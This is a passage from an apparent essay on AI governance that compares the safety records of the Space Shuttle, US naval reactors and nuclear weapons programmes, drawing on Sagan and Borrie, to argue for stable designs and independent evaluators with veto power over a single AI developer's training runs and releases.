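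Sagan's *The limits of safety* gives examples of incidents that disappeared from official histories, and argues that cover-ups and political manoeuvring limited what anyone learned from the rest. An officer who reported a near accident risked his career, and his service risked losing a mission or part of its budget. Secrecy made it easier to say nothing and kept outsiders from noticing a pattern. False alarms recurred, perhaps as a result. In October 1962 a test tape helped convince radar operators in New Jersey that Cuba had launched a missile at Florida. In November 1979 data from a training exercise got into the main warning computers and again looked like an attack.

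The blog post *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* (Milan, 2016) quotes Sagan's verdict that the military did worse than people knew but better than they should have expected. Sagan blamed the limits of organisations in general and did not think these ones were incompetent. *A Limit to Safety* (Borrie, 2014) applies normal accident theory to the systems for alerting and launching nuclear forces, and disputes the assumption that nobody has come close to using a nuclear weapon by mistake. Both rely on incidents that became public, so neither shows how many others there were.

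A single AI developer that worked in secret would have the same reasons to hide near misses, and its technology would be harder to control. A warhead is inert until somebody arms it, and designers can build in switches that prevent an explosion whatever its handlers do, but an AI agent acts by itself. Governments can also get the deterrence they want from nuclear weapons while keeping them in storage, whereas an AI system brings little benefit until people use it, so the developer's exposure would keep growing.

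### Stable technology and independent challenge

| | Space Shuttle | US naval reactors | US nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who was at risk | Crews; to a small extent, people under the flight path | Crews living beside the reactor; people in ports | Crews and neighbours; whole countries in a mistaken war |
| Record | 135 flights | Over 7,700 reactor-years | Over 1,000 test explosions; 32 acknowledged accidents; an unknown number of near accidents |
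| Who could judge the operator | Safety staff without enough authority; commissions after accidents | Mainly its own technical staff; occasional visitors | The other laboratory, for designs; few outsiders, for military handling |
| What happened | Two losses with similar organisational causes | No reported reactor accident | No accidental nuclear explosion; repeated false alarms |

These cases show that a single operator can be very safe or can repeat its failures. Three cases can't show which is more likely, especially since they are famous for their successes or failures. Choosing the Soviet navy instead of the US navy would have given a much worse impression of state monopolies. The cases can still suggest what to look for, and two explanations for their different records seem plausible.

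Stable technology is one factor. Naval Reactors has improved the same type of reactor since the 1950s, and the weapons laboratories maintain designs that they tested before 1992. The Shuttle's basic design also changed little in thirty years, but the Columbia board still considered it developmental because NASA was flying it without fully understanding it. Safety seems to benefit from a design that the operator understands and keeps within its original limits. A frontier AI developer would find this very hard to copy. If it kept the same design for decades, it would no longer be building frontier AI, though it could wait until it understood one system before starting the next.

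The other is technical challenge from people who don't have to meet the budget or the deadline. Naval Reactors and the weapons laboratories both had this, while NASA's safety offices depended on the programmes they checked. The Columbia board also cites the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit with about 2,200 technical staff that independently verifies that the US Air Force's rockets are ready for launch. Those rockets failed 2.9 per cent of the time, compared with 14.6 per cent for commercial ones. Some of this gap may be because the Air Force's rockets were older and better tested, so it probably overstates the effect of the checking.

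People who challenge a programme's safety decisions also need the power to stop the work. In 2002 a task force supported by RAND proposed that an independent safety body hold one of three "keys" to every Shuttle launch, with NASA and its contractor holding the others. NASA had not given anyone outside the programme such a veto when Columbia launched the following January. A single AI developer's evaluators could hold a similar veto over each large training run and release, provided that the developer did not pay their salaries or decide when their jobs ended.
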